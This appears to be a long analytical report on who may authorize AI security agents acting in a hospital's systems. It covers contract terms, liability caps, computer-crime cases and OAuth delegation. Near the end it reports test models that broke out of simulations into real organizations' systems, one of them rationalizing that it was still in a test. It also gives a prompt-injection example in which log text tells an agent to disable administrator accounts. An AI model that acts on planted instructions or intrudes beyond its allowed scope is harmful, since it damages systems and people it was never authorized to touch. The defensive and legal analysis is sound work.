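The hospital and its provider could settle most of these points in a table attached to their contract. The "duty manager" below is the person at the hospital with authority to decide at that hour.

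| Action | Can anyone reverse it? | Who approves it | Time limit | Who undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the server's memory and logs | Yes, by deleting the copies, which may hold patient data | Pre-authorized | Provider keeps the copies for 30 days | Provider |
| Isolate an office laptop | Yes, within minutes | Pre-authorized | Hospital reviews it the next working day | Provider |
| Block the medication server's internet traffic but leave the wards connected | Yes, within minutes | Pre-authorized | 60 minutes | Provider |
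| Isolate the medication server completely | The connection, yes; a missed dose, no | Duty manager, by telephone | 30 minutes, unless the duty manager renews it | Provider, on the duty manager's order |
| Disable a clinician's account | Yes, but the clinician cannot place orders meanwhile | Duty manager | End of the shift | Hospital's IT staff |
| Reconnect an isolated server | Not fully, if an intruder spreads first | Duty manager, after hearing from the provider | Provider watches the server for 24 hours | Provider, by isolating it again |
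| Patch or restart the server | The patch, usually; lost memory, no | Duty manager, once the provider has copied the memory | Agreed maintenance hours | Vendor |

When the time limit on an isolation expires, the server should stay isolated while the provider calls the next person on the hospital's list. If the isolation ended automatically after 30 minutes, an intruder could wait for the server to come back online.

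With this table in force, the provider's agent would have blocked the server's internet traffic at 2:10 and called the duty manager. The wards could have kept placing orders, so the hospital's agent would have found no outage to repair. The vendor's agent, which connects over the internet, could not have reached the server at 2:25. A partial block is riskier than full isolation because an intruder could still move from the server to other machines inside the hospital. The hospital would accept that risk to keep its medication system running.

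Some services could not carry out the table as written. Microsoft's clients cannot set permissions by type of action, so its analysts cannot treat a partial block and a full isolation differently on the same server. Secureworks comes closer because its clients authorize specified actions. Trend Micro also offers automatic or manual approval for its response actions.

The last row concerns a vendor that has not signed the contract, so the hospital would also have to put the rule on patches and restarts into the vendor's support contract and give the vendor some way to learn that an investigation has begun.

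### Warranties and indemnities

If the provider makes a mistake anyway, the hospital will look first at the warranty, a promise about the quality of the service, but the warranty remedies in CrowdStrike's and Arctic Wolf's terms do not pay for an outage. CrowdStrike promises to perform its services professionally and to industry standards. If it fails, the client's only remedy under the warranty is for CrowdStrike to repeat the work or refund the fees for it. These terms are undated and may have been replaced, since they still refer to Privacy Shield, an EU-US data-transfer arrangement that the EU's highest court struck down in 2020. Under Arctic Wolf's August 2026 terms, the company similarly repairs or replaces a product that does not work as documented, or refunds prepaid fees.

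Some providers add a separate warranty for security breaches. For its Falcon Complete service, CrowdStrike (2021) agreed to cover certain expenses from a security incident, up to a cap, but excluded incidents that began before the warranty applied. Arctic Wolf offers a warranty through an outside company, and clients must enroll in it separately from signing the order. These warranties cover successful attacks, so a hospital would probably have nothing to claim if its provider isolated a healthy server.

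Arctic Wolf and CrowdStrike both warn that their products are not designed or intended for life-support systems, or for any application where a failure could lead to death or severe injury. A hospital's medication server arguably fits that description, since a patient can die from a missed or doubled dose. The hospital should settle in writing whether the provider accepts the server as part of the service, because otherwise it may learn only after an accident that it was using the product outside its intended purpose.

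An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Arctic Wolf and CrowdStrike both indemnify clients against claims that the vendor's products infringe someone's intellectual property. Neither company's standard indemnity would cover a lawsuit from the family of a patient who received a dose late.

In return, CrowdStrike's clients warrant that they control the systems and have authorized its access as computer-crime laws require. Arctic Wolf requires a client that does not own a network to get the owner's consent. If the hospital rents its server from a data centre and forgets to get the data centre's consent, and the data centre makes a claim against Arctic Wolf, the hospital may have to pay for Arctic Wolf's defence. The provider thus relies on the hospital's word about who can authorize the agent, but that does not bind a data centre that never agreed.

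Sophos also has clients accept that letting it change their systems may interrupt service, and that refusing may allow an attack to get worse. If a client refuses a request and the attack gets worse, Sophos accepts no liability for the resulting damage. A duty manager who keeps the medication server online at 2:10 for clinical reasons is therefore also taking a financial risk on the client's behalf.

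### What a ten-hour outage costs

A liability cap is the most a provider will pay, however large the client's loss. Arctic Wolf limits its liability to the fees for the twelve months before the event. Suppose the hospital pays its provider $20,000 a month under such a cap. The provider's agent isolates the medication server by mistake, causing a ten-hour outage that costs $50,000 an hour.

- Loss: 10 × $50,000 = $500,000
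- Cap: 12 × $20,000 = $240,000
- Left with the hospital: $500,000 − $240,000 = $260,000

The hospital bears 52% of the loss, and the cap runs out after four hours and 48 minutes. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the provider is liable for every dollar up to the cap. Most contracts also exclude whole categories of damage. If *L* is the loss, *C* the cap and *D* the part of the loss for which the provider is liable after the exclusions, the hospital bears:

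*L* − min(*C*, *D*)

Arctic Wolf's contract excludes lost revenue and damages from interruption or system shutdown, so *D* could be zero. CrowdStrike's contract excludes lost revenue and consequential damages for both parties, and caps liability at the fees for the whole order. For a three-year order at $20,000 a month, the cap would be $720,000. That is more than the hospital's entire loss, but the hospital would recover little if the exclusions remove most of its claim. The table compares four possible contracts for the same outage.

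| Contract | Provider pays at most | Hospital bears at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $240,000, no exclusions | $240,000 | $260,000 |
| Cap of $240,000, exclusions leave $100,000 of the loss | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Cap of $720,000, exclusions leave $100,000 of the loss | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Cap of $240,000, exclusions cover the whole loss | $0 | $500,000 |

Tripling the cap makes no difference in the third row. The hospital might gain more by negotiating for the provider to accept the cost of temporary staff and data recovery as direct loss than by negotiating for a higher cap. The hospital would also need to prove that the provider broke the contract, and an isolation that turns out to have been unnecessary can still have been reasonable on the evidence available at 2:10.

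Service credits add little compensation. Sophos promises clients on its higher tier that each month it will respond to at least 90% of urgent investigations within 60 minutes. It owes nothing unless it misses that target in more than three months out of twelve. The credit is then the lesser of $5,000 or 5% of the fees for the previous billing cycle. A hospital that pays $20,000 a month would get $1,000 off its next subscription. The promise also covers only speed. For a client in Authorize mode, the measured response time ends when an isolation starts, even if the isolation is a mistake.

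Courts do not always enforce these liability limits in full, and Delta Air Lines' lawsuit over CrowdStrike's 2024 outage has raised the question of whether they should. Arctic Wolf's terms for Australian consumers do not limit its liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

### When the provider uses another company's software

Many providers respond to attacks with software they did not make. Under eSentire's *Endpoint Services* (2025), eSentire's analysts monitor a client's machines around the clock, while CrowdStrike's software on those machines can identify and stop threats automatically. If a harmless program is stopped, the client has to find out whether an analyst ordered the action, eSentire configured the software badly, or the software itself made the mistake.

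Each company's terms may make the other responsible to the client. CrowdStrike holds its customers responsible for the acts of any contractor that uses its products on their behalf, and accepts no liability for those acts. When SonicWall's terms conflict with an outside company's, the outside company's terms apply to its own services. Arctic Wolf takes responsibility for its subcontractors, but its general liability cap and exclusions still apply. The hospital could avoid some of this by making its security provider responsible for the whole service, including software made by others, and leaving the provider to recover its costs from the software maker.

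Removing a contractor can be slow too. CrowdStrike customers can often revoke a contractor's access themselves. If they need help, CrowdStrike promises to disable the access within a reasonable time, and at most 72 hours after receiving written notice. The hospital should therefore make sure its own staff can revoke the provider's credential at night.

CrowdStrike also forbids customers from letting a competitor use or view its products. The clause protects trade secrets, but it could hinder the response to an attack. If the hospital used CrowdStrike on its servers and called in a competitor for help, the competitor's staff might need CrowdStrike's permission to look at the console and find out why a machine was offline.

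### Terms for agents that act without an analyst

Since 2025, providers have advertised software that acts more independently. In February 2025, CrowdStrike said its Charlotte AI worked with "customer-defined bounded autonomy", meaning that customers control when automated actions occur. In April, CrowdStrike (2025) announced versions capable of "autonomous reasoning and action". Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* describes a similar form of customer control, in which the client's administrators decide who may enable agents and their actions.

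The contracts have changed less. Sophos's October 2026 description defines a response action as one that Sophos performs "manually or through Sophos's automated systems". Isolation by software is therefore Sophos's own act, subject to the same response mode and limits as isolation by an analyst. Sophos cannot easily argue that the software acted by itself, but a client that chose the Authorize mode has authorized both the software and the staff in advance. Neither Arctic Wolf's August 2026 general terms nor CrowdStrike's undated ones have a separate clause for AI agents.

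The word "agent" can be confusing in these contracts. In eSentire's document, it means the security program installed on each machine. Arctic Wolf makes each party liable for its "agents", listed alongside employees, subcontractors and consultants, and there the word means people or companies. A hospital that wants its provider to answer for a language model's decisions should state that in the contract rather than rely on either meaning.

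When the terms shift responsibility to the client, they do so through configuration. Arctic Wolf makes clients responsible for appropriate procedures and oversight when they use its configurable workflows, including response actions. The more settings the hospital controls, the more easily the provider can argue that the hospital chose the behaviour that caused the outage. That argument is fair if the hospital enabled automatic server isolation, but less fair if the agent combined several permitted steps in a way neither party expected, since the hospital cannot inspect the model and the provider can at least test it.

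The hospital also cannot safely rely on CrowdStrike's advertising. The company's terms replace all earlier statements on the same subject, so a press release about customer control does not become part of the contract. In September 2026, AJ Shipley of CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE that the company had no generalized kill switch, as he understood the question. He pointed instead to limits on an agent's authority, such as granting access only when a task needs it. These limits reduce what an agent can do, but they do not help a duty manager stop one in the middle of a task. Many of the companies SiliconANGLE covers also sponsor it, though Shipley's answer is unflattering to CrowdStrike.

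Lawyers have begun to suggest specific clauses. *“Rogue” AI Agents*, from the law firm Hunton, advises customers to define what the AI may do, require human approval for sensitive actions, and get rights to audit the provider and receive notice of incidents. It also recommends tighter terms on changes to the model. That matters for the hospital because a new model could respond differently to the same evidence, even if nobody has changed the permissions table.

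### What governments require

In May 2022, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint advice on the risk that attackers who break into one managed service provider could use its access to reach all its clients. They recommended that contracts set out each side's security duties, and that clients restrict a provider's accounts to the systems it manages and disable them when they are not in use. A provider's agent needs an account that works at any hour, which makes the last recommendation hard to follow. In their 2026 guidance on AI agents, the same agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, treat an agent's "action and execution privileges" as a part of the system's design separate from the tools it can reach.

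The European Union has gone further and made some duties binding through its NIS2 directive, which member states carry out through national laws. The directive covers larger healthcare providers and managed security providers. Each must manage its own cybersecurity risks, and the hospital must take its suppliers into account. After a significant incident, an organization has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities or the national response team, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and a month after that to send a final report. An incident under NIS2 doesn't have to involve an attacker, so ten hours without a medication server could qualify even if the provider's agent had isolated it by mistake. The hospital would have to make its own report, and Sophos excludes advice on breach notification from its incident response.

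Banks and insurers face stricter rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in effect since January 2025, keeps a financial company fully responsible for its legal duties when it hires a technology provider. Its contract with the provider must require help with incidents that involve the provider's service, either free or at a price agreed in advance, and state whether the provider may subcontract important functions. A hospital is outside DORA but could ask for the same clauses. Neither law requires a minimum liability cap, so a provider can comply with both and still leave the client with most of the loss from an outage.

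A 2025 amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act allows certification of managed security services, including incident response. Certification is voluntary unless another law requires it. An independent assessor could examine a provider's staff and procedures, which a hospital can't easily judge itself. The hospital would still have to decide which servers the provider's agent may isolate and name someone to take calls.

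## What statutes and courts say about permission and liability

The hospital's contracts don't bind people outside them, such as a patient who sues the hospital. General law applies to outsiders instead, and under that law authority over a machine can come from several sources.

| Source of authority | Who grants it | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's consent | The organization whose systems the agent enters | The hospital lets its security provider isolate laptops | The host can attach conditions and withdraw consent |
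| User's delegation | A person with an account on the system | A shopper sends an assistant into her store account | The host may refuse the assistant |
| Court order | A judge | The FBI deletes a particular piece of malware from private servers | It covers only the steps and period that the judge approves |
| Statute | A legislature | Japanese police disable a server that is attacking a power company | It covers only the officials and situations that the law names |

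Most of the recent litigation over AI agents concerns a user's delegation.

### Software as a tool in agency law

In law, an agent is a person or company that has agreed to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary by the American Law Institute that US courts often follow, sets out when an agent's act binds the principal.

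An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take an action. The security provider has actual authority to isolate office laptops if its contract says so. If the contract requires a telephone call before the provider isolates the medication server, the provider has no actual authority to isolate that server without calling first.

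An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. Suppose the hospital tells its data centre that the provider handles all its security, and the provider then asks the data centre to disconnect the medication server. The data centre may treat the request as the hospital's, even if the provider skipped the call its contract with the hospital requires. The provider cannot rely on apparent authority against the hospital, because it knows about that requirement.

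Ratification is approval given after the act. If the duty manager learns of the isolation at 2:40, understands its effects and decides to keep it in place, the hospital may have adopted the act as its own. The duty manager has to know the important facts, so a provider that conceals the outage on the wards gains little from an approval.

According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and is an instrument of whoever uses it. Agency rests on consent and gives the agent duties of loyalty and obedience, which a program cannot accept. A program also has no money to pay damages. The hospital's legal agent is therefore the security company, and the AI agent is one of the company's tools.

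In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812.

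Nearly every US state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract for the parties that use them, even if no person reviews the terms. Neither that act nor the *Restatement* settles whose tool a program is when one company builds it, another runs it and a customer gives it a task.

### What "without authorization" means

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Victims can also sue if they have suffered enough loss, usually at least $5,000 within a year. Congress did not define "without authorization", so courts have had to decide whose permission counts.

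In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social media accounts together. In December 2008 it began a promotion that sent invitations through its users' Facebook accounts, with their permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power Ventures' network address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses. Under this ruling, Power Ventures lacked authorization once it received the letter.

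The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can eject that person even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use for his work. The court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they look at permitted information for an improper purpose. It left open whether a limit has to be technical, like a password, or can be a rule in a contract or policy.

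If the software vendor's agent uses its valid login to install a patch outside the agreed hours, the vendor has broken its support contract but, under *Van Buren*, has probably not committed an access offence. The vendor would be in a worse position if the hospital had told it to stay out and disabled its account, and the agent had then got in with another password. In the hypothetical incident, nobody had told the vendor to stay out.

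### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, and the user's own browser then sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant's traffic a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports the complaint's account of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sued on November 4.

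The facts resembled those of *Power Ventures*, since Perplexity had continued after being refused permission and evaded a block. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's complaint, which described the conduct as a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also argued in a public statement that shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

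Perplexity compared its product, Comet, to a person the customer hires. It accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", according to Payments Dive. It also said that Comet keeps a customer's Amazon password on the customer's device and never on Perplexity's servers, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). In court, it argued that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

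A shop can turn away a customer's hired assistant, so the comparison with one was not enough on its own for Perplexity, which also needed its argument that the customer was the only visitor. Both companies also had money at stake. Perplexity accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which more than 300 million people used in 2025, according to PPC Land.

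On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (an order that applies until trial) against Perplexity. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had permitted (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit, which suspended it during the appeal, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, March 17, 2026).

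At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested, as an analogy, that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

When the panel lifted the injunction in August, it relied on the statute's wording. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel found that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted by McCarthy). That finding alone did not clear Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that the panel cited includes companies. According to Ropes & Gray, the deciding fact was that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, the company had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site, and the judges assumed that this was access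 by the company.

The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's theory, using an AI browser might have made ordinary customers criminals. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", in a passage quoted by MediaPost.

Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason, although that law is broader. McCarthy quotes the panel as looking for the person "accessing or causing the access". Perplexity's servers send the browser instructions at each step, so Amazon had a reasonable argument that Perplexity at least caused the access.

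The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. The ruling's weakness is that it depends on a design choice that a customer might never notice. If Perplexity ran the same assistant in a browser on its own servers, its computers would contact Amazon's directly, and the case could come out differently. Ropes & Gray therefore advises developers to keep the user's device as the point of contact. Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy's article appeared, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. He writes that at some undefined point, the law treats the provider as the one acting.

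If the security provider and the vendor run their agents on their own machines and connect directly to the hospital's server, the ruling would give those agents little protection. It would matter more to a doctor who used a browser assistant to enter orders in software that the vendor hosts.

After the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling covered only the evidence then before the court, so new technical evidence could change the outcome at trial. Judge Chesney has scheduled the trial for September 27, 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

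Amazon is using its terms against other agents too. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, and showed Muse's users a message saying that unauthorized AI agents violate the conditions they had accepted. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from its public profiles, suggests that contract claims can succeed where CFAA claims fail. hiQ won on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

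Contract claims could expose users to liability, since Amazon's customers have accepted its conditions and may be the ones in breach. Goldman worries that people could take on serious legal risk by failing to check the terms of every site they visit, but he accepts that a store has a fair interest in enforcing a clear refusal.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines had allowed CrowdStrike's security software onto its computers, so the two companies are disputing what that permission covered. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows machines around the world in July 2024, Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October.

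Delta's claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, fraud and computer trespass. Delta said it had switched off automatic updates, and that CrowdStrike had sent this one anyway through a route Delta had not authorized. It also alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike replied that Delta had turned down its help and had recovered more slowly than other airlines because Delta's technology was outdated.

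CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss most of the case, arguing that Delta was presenting a contract dispute as a tort, a civil wrong independent of any contract. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass go forward. She also kept a narrower fraud claim, which alleges that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to create an unauthorized "back door" into Delta's computers.

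CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Georgia law would limit Delta's damages to single-digit millions of dollars even if Delta won. But in Georgia, a contractual cap on liability generally does not apply to gross negligence, so Delta could recover far more if it proves that claim.

The trespass claim is closer to the problems that AI agents raise. Georgia's statute covers someone who uses a computer knowing that they lack authority and intending to alter it, damage it or interfere with its programs. CrowdStrike intended to change Delta's machines, though not to crash them. If altering a machine without permission is enough, a vendor whose agent installs a patch against the hospital's instructions could face the same claim, even if the patch works.

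The judge had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, so Delta would still have to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent and lacked permission. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed airline passengers' separate suit against CrowdStrike because federal law on airline services overrode their state claims. A federal judge in Atlanta had meanwhile let some passengers pursue Delta over refunds, so Delta was still facing claims from its own customers while it tried to recover its losses from CrowdStrike.

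### Police clean-ups on private machines

A court can authorize changes to a computer without its owner's consent. In April 2011 the US Justice Department sued the unnamed operators of Coreflood, malware that stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers. A federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' command servers with one run by a non-profit organization. When an infected machine in the United States contacted the new server, the server sent back a command to stop running Coreflood.

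The government promised not to look at any information stored on the machines. The stop command left the malware in place, so Coreflood started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, and the server had to send the command again. The FBI asked the owners it could identify for written consent to remove the malware completely. About two dozen organizations agreed, and the FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands on their behalf.

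By April 2021, attackers had used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install web shells, small programs that let them control a server remotely. That month, a federal court in Texas issued a warrant allowing the FBI to copy and delete the web shells that remained on hundreds of US servers. The warrant let the FBI act without the owners' consent and notify them afterwards. The FBI sent each web shell a command to delete itself, but it did not patch Exchange or look for other malware, so a server could be hacked again if its owner did nothing more.

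In a similar operation, the FBI removed PlugX, a program that a Chinese state-backed group had used to steal information, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It acted under nine warrants, the last of which expired on January 3, 2025. French police and the security company Sekoia had found that they could send PlugX a command to delete itself. Before using the command, the FBI tested it to check that it did not affect a computer's normal functions or collect the owner's data. After the removals, the FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

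In each operation, the judge could review a fixed command that investigators understood. An AI agent with a warrant to "remove the intruder" would choose its commands while it ran, so a judge could not know beforehand which files it might delete. A warrant could instead list the actions the agent may take and require a person to approve any others.

The hospital's security provider could not rely on such a warrant, because the CFAA's exception for lawful investigative and protective work covers only government agencies. The provider would need another company's consent for its agent to follow the intruder into that company's server. Members of Congress have proposed letting victims of hacking act outside their own networks, but Congress has not passed such a law.

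Japan has given its officials a more general power. A law its parliament passed in May 2025 lets specially designated police officers access and disable a server used in a cyberattack when leaving it alone could cause serious harm. On the prime minister's orders, the Self-Defense Forces can do the same against sophisticated foreign attacks. The law takes effect in stages through 2027.

Under Japan's law, officials normally need prior approval from a new independent commission. In an emergency they can act first and notify the commission afterwards, and for servers abroad they must consult the foreign minister. The FBI's warrants each dealt with one kind of malware on machines in the United States, whereas Japan's law can cover a previously unseen attack from a server in another country. This makes Japan's process faster, but the commission has more to judge in less time. The commission also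 cannot consent on behalf of the country where the server is located.

### Intent when an agent exceeds its instructions

Most computer misuse offences require intent. The CFAA applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a person commits an offence only if they intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorized, though they need not have a particular computer in mind. These rules fit an operator that sends its agent into a system after the owner has refused permission, but they are harder to apply when the agent goes somewhere its operator never meant it to go.

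At the Perplexity hearing, Judge Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel did not need to answer because it decided the case based on who had accessed Amazon's computers.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test broke into real organizations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but their instructions did not limit where they could look. A configuration error had left the test machines online, and Anthropic said neither it nor its testing partner had known. On that account, the staff intended to attack a simulated target, and it would be hard to show that they intended to enter a real company's systems or knew they were doing so.

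A prosecutor might point to the model's reasoning as evidence of knowledge. One model considered whether publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A person who did that might look wilfully blind. In another incident, a model recognized that its target was real and stopped, although it had already broken in. Such reasoning can show what an agent was responding to, but a model can't be a defendant under current law, and treating its reasoning as the company's knowledge would be a large step.

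Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), over trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The majority decided whether one side had known of the mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote the code. The majority limited this approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The approach works less well for a language model, because no programmer writes its individual decisions.

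Recklessness fits better because it means ignoring a known risk. The CFAA makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but the original access must still be intentional. After July 2026, a developer that ran such a test without checking the network connection would struggle to claim that it had not known of the risk. So would the hospital's software vendor if it had left its agent running unchanged after the agent had once used a stolen password.

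Civil negligence claims do not require intent. The injured party has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused the harm. This may be hard to prove, since the party that caused the incident held the main records in both Anthropic's case and an earlier one at OpenAI, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

A new European Union product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a hospital patient harmed by a defective agent could claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence, but the hospital could not recover its own business losses.

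### The European investigations and the research exemption

European regulators are treating the 2026 break-ins as a possible failure of risk management, which does not depend on intent. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that left their test environments and hacked outside organizations. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the investigations could begin in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the companies' replies.

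The Commission's AI Office sent those requests in October because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc reports that the office also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organizations based in the EU.

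The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under this exemption because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

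The text of the act supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents reached real systems. But the act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and the escape was accidental. The Commission has a stronger argument based on the duties of companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models. These companies must assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Those duties would mean little during development if the exemption removed all testing from the act. The companies can reply that the duties begin only once a model is on the market, so the Commission may have to establish when each model involved went on sale.

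A fine would not compensate the organizations that the agents entered. They would have to bring their own claims under national law.

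## How credentials carry authority from one organization to another

When the security provider's agent asks to isolate the hospital's medication server, the software that controls the server has to accept or refuse at once, and it can check little besides the credential sent with the request. For software that acts on someone else's behalf, that credential is usually issued under OAuth 2.0, a family of internet standards developed by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

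### Access tokens and scopes

OAuth lets people give an application access to an account without giving it their password. The resource owner is the person or organization that controls the data or machine. The client is the application that requests access. An authorization server confirms that the owner agrees and issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to its requests. The resource server holds the data or controls the machine, and accepts requests that carry a valid token. In this case, the hospital is the resource owner, the provider's agent is the client, and the resource server is the control software that isolates and reconnects machines.

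OAuth uses "scope" narrowly, to mean a list of named permissions such as `logs.read` or `server.isolate`. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that scopes limit what an application may do for a user but do not define what the user may do. A nurse who may not restart a server cannot give an agent that right by approving a scope, so the resource server still has to check the nurse's own permissions.

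Bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, are the most widely deployed kind of access token, according to *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026). A system can instead require the client to prove with each request that it also holds a private key, which makes a stolen token useless without the key.

### Valid tokens and unauthorized actions

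In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

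An AI agent is easy to confuse in this way because it reads text that strangers may have written. Suppose the intruder writes an instruction in the medication server's log for investigators to disable two administrators' accounts. If the provider's agent follows this instruction, it will send the request with a genuine token whose signature, expiry time and scope are all valid. The token shows that the hospital lets this agent disable accounts, but not that anyone wanted these two disabled.

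Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting the damage by dividing the work between agents. In their example, a design document contains a hidden instruction to push code into production. The agent that reads documents doesn't have permission to change the repository, so the instruction fails unless someone separately gave that permission to a coding agent. The provider could likewise use one agent to read logs and another to disable accounts. The first agent might still pass on a false finding, so the division helps only if the second agent or a person checks the finding.

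The resource server can also demand approval for a particular action. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes an early draft that would work as follows on the medication server:

1. The agent asks the control software to isolate the server.
2. The control software refuses and returns a signed description of the action, with the reason it needs approval.
3. The agent passes the description on, and the client software presents it to the hospital's authorization server.
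4. The authorization server asks the right person, here the duty manager.
5. If the duty manager agrees, the authorization server issues a token for that action only, and the agent tries again.

The control software signs the description, so the agent cannot show the duty manager a milder version. DeCock, whose employer sells authorization software, contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which the agent's own program asks for confirmation and the host cannot verify the answer.

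Some evidence suggests that checks on the agent's side are weak. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a false negative rate of 81% on authorization questions. The evaluators deliberately made the questions ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. A check by the host can also fail, since at 2:10 in the morning it works only if the duty manager answers.

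### Naming the agent in the token

A host that wants to hold someone to account needs to know who used the token. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) defines how a client swaps one token for another and distinguishes two results. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the host cannot tell the agent from that user. Under delegation, the new token identifies both. The client submits one token for the user and another for the agent, and the authorization server may add an "act" claim, a named statement inside the new token that identifies the agent as the current actor. A related claim, "may_act", identifies a party that is allowed to become the actor.

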